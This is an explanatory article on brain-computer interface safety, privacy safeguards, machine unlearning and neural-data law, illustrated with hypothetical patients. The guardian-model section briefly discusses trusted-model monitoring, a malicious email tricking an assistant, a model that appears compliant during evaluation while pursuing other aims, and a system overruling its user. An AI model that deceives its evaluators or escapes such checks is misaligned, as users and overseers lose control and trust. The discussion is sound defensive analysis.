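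The newspaper reported that the computer learned to recognise the password with 98.75% accuracy. That is the share of all 80 trials it got right, not the share of intended keywords it caught, and half of the trials had no keyword. The single error could have been a missed keyword or a false unlock. If it was a false unlock, the system wrongly opened in 1 of the 40 trials without a keyword, or 2.5%. If it was a missed keyword, there were no false unlocks in those 40 trials, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a true rate of about 7%. Even if the system had caught 98.75% of intended keywords, Ruth couldn't tell from that alone how often it opens by mistake.

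False unlocks matter more at home than in the laboratory because the detector has to listen all day. Say it checks 10,000 intervals a day, which is one every six seconds or so over 16 waking hours, and wrongly unlocks in 0.01% of them. (Both figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a keyword system in daily use.)

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 false unlock a day

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. Reducing them to one a month would require a false-alarm rate about 30 times lower, or roughly 0.0003%. Testing for such a low rate would take a long time, since even showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% requires about 30,000 intervals, or three full days, without a false unlock.

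Kunz and colleagues also built the detector's language model to give a sentence equal chances of beginning with or without the keyword, which matched their experiment. With those even odds, neural evidence of 3 to 1 in favour of the keyword makes it the more likely reading. If the model instead gave the keyword a 1 in 1,000 chance of beginning a sentence, the same evidence would leave odds of about 333 to 1 against it. That setting would cause fewer false unlocks at home, but Ruth would have to repeat the keyword more often.

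Researchers can measure false activation directly. *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* reports that in two people with vocal-tract paralysis, a speech decoder never switched on by mistake during sustained periods of listening, reading or mental imagery. The researchers had trained its speech detector on brain activity from reading and listening so that it could learn to ignore them. They note that listening did trigger a decoder in an earlier study of healthy speakers. This is the right kind of test, and it gives stronger evidence the longer it runs. If there are no false activations in one hour, the true rate could still be as high as three an hour, but if there are none in 100 hours, it is probably at most one every 33 hours.

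Khajehnejad and colleagues want evaluations of speech interfaces to cover safeguards against unintended decoding as well as offline accuracy. Useful figures to publish would include the number of false unlocks per day and how long the system stays open after each one. A false unlock might expose a stray thought if the system closes after one sentence, but it could expose an afternoon of thoughts if the system stays open until the user thinks a closing word, particularly if the detector misses that word too. A tone at every unlock would at least let the user notice false ones, since only the user knows whether they thought the keyword.

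### A stop signal outside the decoder

If the system unlocks by mistake and Ruth can lock it again only with another thought, she depends on the detector that has just failed. A person who can move might pull out a plug, but someone who can't needs a stop signal that works even when the decoder's computer has frozen.

Eye movement is the best-tested option. In *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)* (2014), Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues combined brain signals with eye signals to make a motorised hand support safer. Electrodes beside the eyes detect a change in voltage when the person looks sharply left or right. In later versions, brain activity closes the hand, and a glance to the side opens it or stops it from closing.

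Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, tested how fast people could use such a veto. Eight healthy people and four with tetraplegia controlled two hand exoskeletons shown on a screen. A glance of less than a second stopped the movement, and a longer one switched between the hands. If the computer detected a brain command and a veto at the same time, it obeyed the veto. Eleven of the 12 participants stopped all unintended closing within two seconds, the time a hand took to close completely. The twelfth had tetraplegia, so the veto met this safety standard for only three of the four people who resembled its intended users.

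The hands in that test existed only on a screen, whereas a physical one can pinch the user. *The Berlin bimanual test for stroke survivors (BeBiT-S)* describes a later use of the same kind of veto with a hand exoskeleton worn by stroke survivors. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, the eye signal had a hit rate of 94.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, compared with 64.7% and 17.0% for the brain signal. The eye signal is clearly better, but a stop command relying on it would still fail about once in 18 attempts at that hit rate.

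Nann and colleagues' design has another weakness if we treat it as an emergency stop. The brain and eye signals went through the same amplifier and software platform, so a crash could have disabled both, even though a misread brain signal couldn't block the veto. For Ruth, the eye signal should go to a small separate unit that can disconnect the assistant and leave her speech decoder running.

Each of the other options can fail. A switch that detects muscle activity can respond to a twitch of the cheek or eyebrow too weak to press a button, but spasms can also trigger it, and ALS will probably weaken the muscle Ruth has chosen. Some people with very advanced ALS also lose control of their eyes. Ruth's sister can pull a plug if she is awake, is in the room and understands what Ruth wants, but she may disagree with Ruth.

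Permission can also expire by itself. The assistant then stops unless Ruth renews its permission, so a dead battery or a misread command ends in refusal. The drawback is frequent renewal. With one-hour permissions, she would renew 16 times in a waking day, and if she wanted the assistant to stop at a random moment, she would wait half an hour on average. With four-hour permissions, she would renew four times and wait two hours on average. Expiry therefore works better as a backup than as an emergency stop. It fails if the decoder can mistake a stray signal for a renewal, or if the assistant can change the clock. In a device such as Martin's stimulator, expiry would have to trigger the safe state his clinician has set rather than suddenly end treatment.

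Ruth would benefit from having two of these, chosen so that the same event is unlikely to disable both. If an eye signal and a muscle switch each independently failed 5.7% of the time, both would fail about once in 300 attempts. But fatigue could easily affect both at once, which is a reason to combine one of them with expiry. Because her illness will progress, her sister should also run a drill about once a week, in which the assistant starts a harmless task and Ruth stops it.

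### When deleted recordings still exist

A person can see that a device is off, but not that every copy of a file has been deleted. Ruth's recordings may be on her phone, on the manufacturer's servers, in backups and with outside companies. If she asks the manufacturer what it still holds and it answers "nothing", she again has to take its word for it.

Hanley and colleagues report that some consumer neurotechnology companies may keep data after a user deletes her account. Many also reserve the right to share de-identified data, but removing a name from a brain recording doesn't make it anonymous. *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) explains that the features a model uses to recognise, say, an imagined fist movement also carry a good deal of information about who the person is. The paper proposes adding a carefully designed disturbance to each recording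 so that models can learn the task but not the person's identity. That might protect recordings Ruth shares in future, but it can't change copies that other companies already have.

Encryption makes deletion easier to check. If Ruth holds the only key and every stored copy of her data is encrypted, she can make all the copies unreadable, including forgotten backups, by destroying the key. But she can't verify that the company never kept an unencrypted copy while processing her data.

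### Taking a person out of a trained model

Deleting recordings leaves the models trained on them unchanged. A very simple model shows why. Suppose a company measures one feature of brain activity in 100 people and keeps only the average, which is 5.0. Ruth's value was 9. If the company deletes her file, the stored average is still 5.0, and she is still part of it. To take her out, the company has to calculate:

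(100 × 5.0 − 9) / 99 ≈ 4.96

It needs Ruth's value to correct the model, so it has to make the correction before it deletes the file. A neural network has no formula for this correction. Training adjusts its weights in many small steps, each of which depends on the ones before it, so Ruth's influence is spread across the weights and mixed with everyone else's.

Removing that influence is called machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, treats it as part of deletion: when a user leaves, a company should erase her data from the database and their influence from its trained models. *TraceHiding* (2025), which concerns models trained on people's movements from place to place, sets out the usual standard. Let D_t be the full training data, D_u the data to forget and D_r the rest. M_t is the model trained on everything, and M_r is a model trained only on D_r. An unlearning method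 U should then give:

U(M_t, D_u) ≈ M_r

The corrected model should be like one that never had her data. In another survey, called *Machine Unlearning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish exact methods, which remove the data's influence thoroughly, from approximate ones, which reduce it only as far as they efficiently can.

The most rigorous way to remove a person's data completely from a model is to train the model again without it. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this impractical for models of any significant size, and notes that training Meta's Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million hours of computing on specialised chips. A company couldn't repeat that every time someone left. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a method that needs less computing, in which the company divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on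 each, and combines their answers. When someone leaves, the company retrains only the model for her group. But it has to plan for this from the start, and the combined system may be less accurate.

Cost is a weaker excuse for failing to remove a person's recordings from a brain decoder. A company can discard a decoder trained for Ruth alone. Shared brain models use far less data than the largest language models, and companies replace them regularly, so a company could often reasonably leave her recordings out of the next version and retire the old one by a fixed date.

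Retiring a model works only while the company controls every copy. Hanley and colleagues give the example of Neurosity, a start-up that openly released a brain foundation model. It built the model on a hospital's EEG archive, probably supplemented with data from its own device. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep using it, whatever the company later promises a customer.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than full retraining, but it can hide information without removing it. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models that had supposedly forgotten particular texts. With some methods, the models retained on average about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After the researchers compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Brain models may behave differently, but the result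 is a reason not to accept a single test as proof that information has been removed.

Outsiders can use a membership inference attack to try to work out from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a person's data. Hanley and colleagues discuss the technique mainly as a threat, because it could reveal that someone took part in an epilepsy study. Ruth could use it to detect that a company had kept her data in its model. Researchers have demonstrated it on neuroimaging models and EEG classifiers, but not yet on brain foundation models. A positive result would be evidence against the company, but a negative one might only mean that the test was too weak.

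Inspecting the weights can't prove that a company left out a particular piece of data either. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with and without that data can produce the same weights. They concluded that a company can only demonstrate unlearning by letting outsiders audit the procedure it used. In Ruth's case, an auditor would have to check the list of recordings used to train the next version of the model and confirm that the company trained it from scratch rather than from the old weights.

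## Which technical safeguards limit what the AI can reach?

An auditor can find out that a company kept Ruth's recordings, but by then the company may have had them for months. If the recordings never leave her house, the company can't keep them. Engineers can build limits of this kind into the implant, the unit that receives its signals, the phone or the company's servers. Some of these limits have protected patients for decades, while others have been proposed but not built.

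### Fewer electrodes and a cap on current

Recording from fewer electrodes is the simplest limit, but it makes speech decoding less accurate. Francis Willett and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doubling the number of electrodes cut their speech decoder's error rate by nearly half. With a smaller array, Ruth would get many more wrong words.

Even a few EEG channels can reveal something about a person's mental state. In *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification*, Gül, Gülümser and colleagues (2026) used four-channel recordings from Muse headbands to classify people as neutral, relaxed, concentrating or drowsy. Their model was right 50.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It did best on drowsiness, at 78%, but all the drowsy recordings came from one of the two datasets they combined, so the model may partly have recognised the dataset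 rather than the drowsiness.

A device that stimulates also needs a limit on its output. Martin's clinician sets his range of 2 to 3 milliamps on a tablet, so a software fault or a stranger with access could change it. A hardware cap is built into the circuit, so no program can raise it. Many implanted stimulators have a capacitor in line with each electrode that lets brief pulses through but blocks a steady current. This protects the tissue from the damage a steady current would cause, even if the software freezes with the output on.

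The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, removed hardware interlocks that an earlier model had and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. The earlier model had one of the same software errors, but its interlocks prevented overdoses, so the error only blew fuses.

The same hardware cap has to suit every patient, and some need far more current than Martin, so it has to be well above 3 milliamps. It can prevent burns, but not dyskinesia or mania. Martin therefore also needs his clinician's limits, and the program that adjusts his current should have no command for changing them. Similarly, an insulin pump's cartridge caps the total dose, but it may hold 300 units, several days' supply.

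### Locking the implant without locking out the ambulance

*Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* predicts that implants for home use will need a wireless link, which outsiders could exploit, though Harrell has managed at home with a cable. *Cybersecurity of brain–computer interfaces* recommends encrypting the data and giving each user as few rights as possible. It says a username and password are often enough for an EEG headset, but recommends two separate proofs of identity for implants and neurostimulators. Its example is a brain-controlled wheelchair, which shouldn't pair over Bluetooth with just any phone but could require both the user's brainwaves and an app.

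Identifying Ruth by her brainwaves would suit her because she can't type a code. But her illness may change them. She also couldn't replace them after a leak, as she could a password, so the implant should compare them with a copy stored on her own equipment.

Implants also need protection against false updates, usually a digital signature that lets the device reject software its manufacturer hasn't approved. Genuine updates carry some risk too. In 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States. Installing it took about three minutes in a clinic, and Abbott put the chance of a complete loss of function at 0.003%. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if every patient had accepted the update. Nobody had yet reported an attack that harmed a patient. If the manufacturer of a device that requires signed updates disappears, nobody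 can repair the software unless someone else holds a copy of the signing key.

Monitoring can catch what the other defences miss. *A Cybersecure P300-Based Brain-to-Computer Interface against Noise-Based and Fake P300 Cyberattacks* describes systems that use cameras and other sensors to block dangerous choices. Such a system could stop a wheelchair from driving down a staircase, whether the command came from an attacker or a decoding error. The sensors add cost, though, and a false alarm could leave the user stuck.

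Security restrictions on a device can keep out its owner as well as attackers. Some older Medtronic insulin pumps accepted wireless commands from other people's equipment, and Medtronic recalled them in 2019. People with diabetes had been buying these pumps second-hand because the same weakness let them build their own systems for adjusting insulin automatically (closed loops), years before most could buy one.

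Emergencies are the hardest case. Suppose Martin collapses while travelling and a surgeon needs to put his stimulator into a known state before operating. The surgeon doesn't have the password, and Martin can't give it. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in heart implants.

| Proposal | How emergency staff get in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's code | They ring a hotline | The company may be closed or bankrupt |
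| Code on a bracelet | They read it | The patient may lose it, and anyone nearby can copy it |
| Wearable guard | They take it off, and the implant then accepts any programmer | The patient has to wear and charge it |
| Close-range access | They hold the programmer against the body | It keeps out only distant attackers |
| Heartbeat matching | They touch the patient with a programmer, which compares its reading with the implant's | The implant needs a heart sensor, and the heartbeat may be abnormal |

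Tamara Denning and colleagues proposed the wearable guard in 2008. She and others later discussed several designs with 13 people who had heart implants. The patients' preferences differed, partly because some disliked a visible reminder of their condition. Masoud Rostami and colleagues proposed heartbeat matching in 2013 and tested it mainly on recorded heart signals. None of this work shows how quickly an ambulance crew could access a patient's implant.

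The conflict becomes easier to manage if the emergency route can do very little. It could put Martin's stimulator into the safe state his clinician programmed, or turn it off, without letting anyone raise the current or read his recordings. Someone who misused it could still hurt him, but less than they could with full control.

### Commands in place of recordings

Ruth's implant has to send out some data, but not all of it has to leave the house. In a speech implant with 256 electrodes, like Harrell's, each stage of decoding sharply reduces the amount of data.

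| What leaves her equipment | Amount per second | What a recipient could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage from every electrode | 7,680,000 numbers | Whatever any future decoder can extract |
| Two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds | 25,600 numbers | Attempted speech and traces of inner speech |
| Probabilities for 39 phonemes and silence every 80 milliseconds | 500 numbers | The words and the likely alternatives |
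| Text at 30 words a minute | About 3 characters | The words, and how fast she wrote them |

The second stage cuts the data 300-fold but protects very little, because Kunz and colleagues found inner speech in data of this kind. A company that promises to collect only "processed" signals may mean data from this stage. If Ruth's equipment releases only text, an outside service can't search her recordings for signs of fatigue or illness. The decoder still receives everything, so she also needs a decoder that ignores inner speech.

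Decoding at home works for Harrell, but decoding inside the implant would be harder because the extra computing would drain the battery and warm the surrounding tissue.

Phones and tablets can already accept commands from a brain-computer interface without receiving recordings of brain activity. In May 2025 Apple announced a standard way for these interfaces to operate iPhones and iPads, and in August Synchron showed a man with ALS using it on an iPad. The iPad receives input much as it would from an accessibility switch, but it also sends the decoder information about what is on the screen to improve accuracy.

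Releasing only commands can make medical care harder. The survey *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (2021) notes that clinicians may need the raw signals for a proper diagnosis or a safe prosthesis. Ruth's home unit could keep the last week of encrypted recordings so that she can give them to her doctor if the decoder starts to fail.

### The BCI anonymizer and its successors

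In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed pictures of bank cards, digits and places to people wearing a consumer headset. The brain produces a response called the P300 about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something significant to them. The researchers used these responses to narrow down facts such as a person's bank or home area. Their guesses were much better than chance, but they couldn't read out the answer directly. The review *Brain–computer interface* notes that apps of the period had unrestricted access to brain signals.

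Tamara Bonaci, Ryan Calo and Howard Chizeck proposed the "BCI anonymizer" in 2014. It would split the brain-computer interface's signal into components on the device, pass on only those needed for commands, and never store or transmit the rest. The proposal was a design that had not been tested by users.

The anonymizer is difficult to design because legitimate apps and attacks can use the same signal. One common brain-controlled keyboard flashes letters and selects the one that produces a P300. In the attack, an attacker flashes bank logos and checks for the same response. A filter that removed the P300 would break the keyboard, and releasing only the selected item to the app wouldn't help if the app could put bank logos on the keys. The anonymizer would therefore also have to restrict what an app may show.

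Later researchers have mostly added disturbances to the recordings to hide particular facts. Chen, Li and colleagues hid people's identities this way in six EEG datasets, and models could still learn the task (*User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs*, 2024). Meng, Jiang and colleagues hid identity, gender and experience with brain-computer interfaces at the same time, with almost no loss of performance on the main task (*Protecting Multiple Types of Privacy Simultaneously in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, 2024).

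This result is good for researchers who want to share data, but it is weaker protection for Ruth because someone has to list the secrets in advance. *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that recordings of imagined movement may also reveal depression or seizures, and that detection improves as recordings accumulate. Sadiq and Toorani (2026) point out in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* that the disturbances work against particular models, with no mathematical guarantee against better ones. Much of this work comes from one group, led by Dongrui Wu at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, so independent tests would be valuable.

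In *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) suggest basing privacy limits on what the task needs. They say a system that controls movement in rehabilitation shouldn't build a psychological profile beyond the intention to move. This rule is better than a list of facts to hide because it also covers facts nobody has thought to hide yet.

### Keeping the assistant away from the implant

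Ruth's home unit could give each program only the data it needs and reserve the electrode measurements for her clinic. An app that moves a cursor needs two coordinates and a click, and her assistant needs a finished sentence. If Neuralink opens its planned connection to the motor cortex to outside programmers, how much their programs can reach will depend largely on whether it offers separate permissions like these or one permission for "brain data".

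The link from her speech app to the assistant should run one way. The app sends the assistant a sentence, and the assistant cannot send commands to the implant or change the decoder. If a malicious email tricks the assistant, the damage is limited to the messages and accounts it can already use. That could still be serious, but she would still be able to speak through the app.

The separation makes the decoder work less well, because it lacks access to her messages and contacts. Her contacts could go to the decoder at home, so her brain recordings would not have to go to the assistant's provider.

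Phones have kept apps isolated from one another for years, but there seems to be no published test of this isolation in people with implants. Neuralink's October prototypes showed that an agent can receive decoded commands, but not what else it could reach. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the isolation to extend to the hardware, limiting what each chip can read and which other chips it can communicate with. Otherwise, two programs that look separate could share a compromised chip.

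### Encryption and federated learning

Encryption protects Ruth's data in transit and in storage once they leave the house. It is inexpensive and well tested, but a company that decodes her speech on its servers normally has to decrypt the data first. Encryption therefore keeps out thieves but does little to restrain the company. Computing on data without decrypting them is possible but usually much slower.

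Federated learning lets a company improve a shared decoder without collecting users' recordings. The company sends the model to each user's computer, which trains it on that user's data and returns only the changed weights. The company averages these weights and repeats the process. Xia, Duch and colleagues (2024) note in *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* that commercial systems usually require hospitals, universities and companies to work together, so they need a way to train models without sharing recordings.

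In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) measured the loss in performance on five collections of EEG recordings. They trained a model on all but one person and tested it on the person left out.

| Task | People | All data pooled | Standard federated learning | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements | 10 | 38.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Four imagined movements | 9 | 50.8% | 43.2% | 53.5% |
| Two imagined movements | 14 | 77.5% | 70.8% | 78.1% |
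| Response to a target, healthy people | 10 | 80.8% | 77.2% | 81.6% |
| Response to a target, people with ALS | 8 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 71.5% |

Standard federated learning lost between almost nothing and 7.6 percentage points of accuracy compared with pooling the data. SAFE, the team's own method, did better than pooling, but much of its gain came from rescaling each small batch of recordings by its own average and spread, which the pooled models apparently didn't do. That step alone raised federated accuracy on the six-movement task from 35.5% to 42.3%, so SAFE's result doesn't mean that keeping data apart improves accuracy.

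SAFE also trains on slightly altered signals to resist tampering. When attackers had full access to the model, SAFE scored 27.8% on the six-movement task, compared with 10.3% for standard federated learning. All these tests used existing recordings, and none involved controlling a device.

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the returned weights. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the server read only the combined update. Sadiq and Toorani cite an implementation for clinical EEG that keeps working when a hospital drops out.

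### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. An analyst adds random noise so that the output would look much the same with or without any one person's data. A method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set of outputs S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of a result, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. At ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 20, the factor is about 485 million, which gives very little protection.

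Sadiq and Toorani tried this on EEG from 17 hospital patients, with each patient summarised in 363 numbers. Even at ε = 20, the correlation between the noisy numbers and the originals was only 0.07, because the noise was much larger than the data. Before adding noise, they limited each patient's list to a Euclidean length of 2, so a typical number was no larger than 2/√363, or about 0.1. The noise had a typical size of 1.16, around 11 times as large. At ε = 1, it would be about 140 times as large.

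They released a separate row for each patient, which is a hard case for differential privacy. An average over all 17 patients would need one-seventeenth of the noise for the same guarantee, and an average over thousands would need hardly any. This limits the method's use for brain data, which often come from very small groups.

Gül and colleagues studied federated learning with five participants (four people and one pool of 29 sessions). Protecting the whole model gave an ε of about 100,000, which is effectively no protection. Protecting only the final layer and training in fewer rounds lowered ε to 10.4. Accuracy was 23.9% with or without the added noise, but guessing among the five states would give 20%, so there was little accuracy to lose. The final layer held only 325 of the model's 23,909 weights, and the researchers acknowledge that the rest had no formal protection and remained open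 to attack.

An implant company with only a few dozen participants is in a similar position. Differential privacy may become useful for headbands with many thousands of users. For Ruth, a personal decoder that stays at home is a better safeguard.

### A guardian model

These safeguards restrict access, but none checks whether the system uses its remaining access for Ruth's benefit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose building a fiduciary's duties into brain foundation models. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must act in the interests of the people who rely on them. The duty of loyalty would bar a model from putting profit or third parties ahead of its user and require it to disclose conflicts of interest. The duty of care would cover competent testing and support for the user's decisions, and the duty of confidentiality would limit who sees the user's brain data.

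One proposed design has two models. The main model decodes brain signals and proposes an action or a data transfer. A guardian model checks each proposal against written rules, such as never exposing brain data without consent, and blocks or redirects any that break them. A restricted computing environment is meant to prevent the main model from bypassing the guardian.

Developers would train the guardian on ratings from ethicists, doctors and lawyers, who would judge its choices in simulated cases, and on examples of how human fiduciaries handle sensitive data. Both kinds of training would use the written rules as a fixed reference. Testers would then try to trick the guardian. Engineers might also be able to prove that the software can't break a few strict rules, such as a ban on sharing raw recordings.

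In one example, a paralysed person reaches with a robotic arm, and the main model detects preparatory activity before she is aware of any intention. The guardian would let this early signal make the arm more responsive but not start the movement, so the arm would start moving later than one that acted on the first sign. The guardian would also compare earlier predictions with what she later did, and trigger a recalibration if they diverged.

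The paper describes no prototype, so we don't know how many harmful actions a guardian would catch, how many harmless ones it would block, or how much delay it would add. The closest tests involved computer code. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) used a weaker, trusted model to check programs written by a stronger one and sent the most suspicious programs to a team of human reviewers, which Ruth doesn't have at home.

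The guardian also needs supervision because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede, a model trained on human feedback can learn to appear compliant during evaluation while pursuing something else. They propose adding safeguards outside the software, including independent audits, monitoring for gradual changes, legal duties and company boards that are accountable for the results. This is sensible, but it brings back most of the human oversight that a guardian might seem to replace.

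They don't discuss errors that both models share. Suppose the main model proposes 100 harmful actions in a year and the guardian catches 90%, so 10 get through. But if 40 of the 100 come from misread brain signals, and the guardian learned from the same recordings, it may misread those signals too. It would then miss all 40, plus 6 of the other 60, and 46 would get through. If both models read "Dina" as "Tina", even a perfectly loyal guardian will approve the message to Tina. A guardian is more useful if it has different evidence, such as Ruth's eye movements, or applies simple rules that don't depend on decoding.

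Measuring Ruth's interests is harder still. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also recognize that an overprotective system could overrule its user's choices. They suggest that Ruth should be able to override the system, which should usually warn her instead of blocking her. If it detects that she is confused or under pressure, it could pause, explain, and go ahead once she shows that she understands.

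But a system that detects confusion has to infer her mental state, and she may want to refuse that kind of access. It could also mistake fatigue for confusion and delay an urgent message. If she wants to write an angry letter to her employer, no measurement of her brain can establish whether sending it would be good for her. The guardian could more reliably enforce limits she has set herself, such as a ban on uploading recordings or a $60 spending limit, because it can check those without judging what she wants.

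## What do laws and official standards require?

Ruth can put a spending limit on a card herself, but she needs the law to make a company delete its copies of her recordings or keep repairing her implant. Few laws mention the brain, and most of the rules that help her come from older areas of law such as data protection, medical devices and research on human subjects. Which rules apply depends on where she lives and whether her device is in a trial or on sale.

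### Consent

Ruth's implant is still in a trial, so her strongest right to say no comes from US federal rules on human research. These bind researchers and companies, and an ethics board or the FDA can stop a study that ignores them. The consent form has to state that refusing or leaving involves "no penalty or loss of benefits to which the subject is otherwise entitled". This is close to unencumbered refusal, but it protects only benefits the subject is already entitled to. Buckwalter was not entitled to his laboratory sessions, so Caltech's board could stop them and still say it hadn't penalised him.

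A stronger rule protects people who buy a headset in the European Union. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and consent is generally invalid if a company won't provide a service without data that the service doesn't need. A manufacturer that switched off a customer's voice because she refused cloud storage would probably violate the GDPR. In a comparable case, the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 over terms that made people accept personalised advertising to use Facebook and Instagram. There seems to be no such case about brain data.

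The GDPR also has "special categories" of data, including health data, for which a company usually needs explicit consent. The list doesn't name brain recordings, but Spain's data-protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor think they often belong on it, according to El Derecho's *El reto para la protección de datos*. An EEG that a neurologist uses to diagnose epilepsy clearly belongs, but one that a headband turns into a relaxation score is harder to place. Britain has the same gap. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* reports that 20 members of the public, on a jury commissioned by the British data regulator in 2026, were surprised that brain data don't automatically get the stronger protection. British ministers can now add types of data to the list without a new act of parliament.

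### "Neural data" in four American states

At least four US states have written neural data into their privacy laws, each with its own definition.

| State, and when its rule took effect | What counts as neural data | What the person gets | Is a mood estimate from heart rate neural data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, which the law protects if someone uses or intends to use them for identification | Consent before processing | Probably not |
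| California, January 2025 | Measurements of either system, but not inferences from "nonneural information" | A right to limit some uses, but no consent beforehand | Probably not |
| Montana, October 2025 | Measurements of either system, but not the physical effects of nerve activity | Express consent | No |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Consent before processing | No |

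Suppose a smartwatch records a pulse of 95 while its owner is sitting down, and the app labels her anxious. Signals from her peripheral nervous system, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, sped up her heart. But the watch used light to measure her blood flow, not her nerve activity, so California's definition of neural data probably doesn't cover the label. Montana's law expressly excludes the downstream effects of nerve activity and lists breathing rate as an example.

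Other laws can also cover what a watch infers about its wearer. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers vital signs and health information that companies infer from other data, and people can sue under it. The EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, which includes bodily signals such as heart rate. Meta's muscle-sensing wristband is harder to classify than the watch. Its signals might count as neural data in California, but Montana's definition excludes "motor activity" and Connecticut's doesn't cover signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord.

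The World Economic Forum (2025) suggests protecting people from inferences about their mental and health states, since AI blurs the line between neural and other data. This approach would treat an inference that someone is anxious the same way whether it came from a watch, a headband or half a minute of speech. It would also cover many ordinary apps, so legislators would have to decide which inferences are serious enough to regulate.

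The four state laws mostly cover consumer products. Colorado, California and Connecticut exempt data from clinical research that follows federal rules, so their laws give Ruth little protection while she is in a trial. On a strict reading, Colorado's law also doesn't cover recordings that a company uses only to estimate someone's mood. Only officials can enforce the neural-data provisions, and they appear to have brought no public cases so far. Legislators in other states, including Massachusetts, Minnesota and Illinois, have introduced similar bills.

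The only federal measure is a proposal, the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act), which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to study neural data for a year and recommend rules. The study would also cover related data such as heart-rate variability and eye movements, so it would at least include the "anxious" label. The bill by itself would give Ruth no new rights. It appears not to have left committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

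For now the FTC relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, points out that the agency has to argue each case separately and can't directly regulate medical devices. It might have a promising case against a company that trains a model on customers' recordings without clearly telling them. Mediafax reports in *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor* that InteraXon, the maker of Muse, does this.

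### Deleting one man's brain data in Chile

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to address brain activity in its constitution. The amendment states that science and technology must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also instructs legislators to take special care to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* (Zhukoff, 2026) traces the idea to Senator Guido Girardi and an international network led by Rafael Yuste.

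Girardi tested it after leaving the Senate, when he bought an Insight, an EEG headset made by the San Francisco company Emotiv. He received the headset on 21 March 2022. According to the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), he opened an account, accepted the company's terms twice and recorded his brain activity with the free licence. Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud, but he couldn't export them without paying for a "PRO" licence. He also complained that the company kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed the account.

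He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the headset in Chile until it had done so. Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented and that the risks he listed were hypothetical. It said he could have withdrawn his consent at any time but had never asked to. It also argued that the research data fell outside Chile's privacy law because they were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics.

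The appeal court in Santiago ruled against him in May 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August. It held that anonymising recordings doesn't remove the need for consent to research, and that accepting a consumer product's terms isn't enough because consent to research must be specific and state the purpose. The judges quoted a Chilean law on human research that lets people withdraw without penalty or loss of benefits. They also held that the authorities should have examined such a device before it went on sale, and noted that the headset lacked a customs certificate.

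The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset. It also ordered the health and customs authorities to review the device and make sure that its sale and data handling complied with the law. The court did not ban sales or order the company to rewrite its policy, although Girardi had asked for both.

It is also unclear how far the order extends beyond the recordings. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* considers the ruling clear on stored information collected through the device but less clear on other matters. Emotiv's software turns EEG into scores for states such as stress and attention. The company presumably had to delete any scores stored in his account, but the court did not address models it might have trained on his data. In November 2026, according to Mediafax, Emotiv acknowledged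 using recordings from some customers' devices to develop an AI model of the brain. After journalists from *Science* asked about this, the company changed its policy to mention the practice and require users' consent.

Zhukoff reports that Chile's bill to turn the constitutional amendment into detailed rules has stalled, so the amendment works mainly as guidance. A general data-protection law, with a new agency and fines, takes effect on 1 December 2026 and may protect future headset buyers more than the constitution has.

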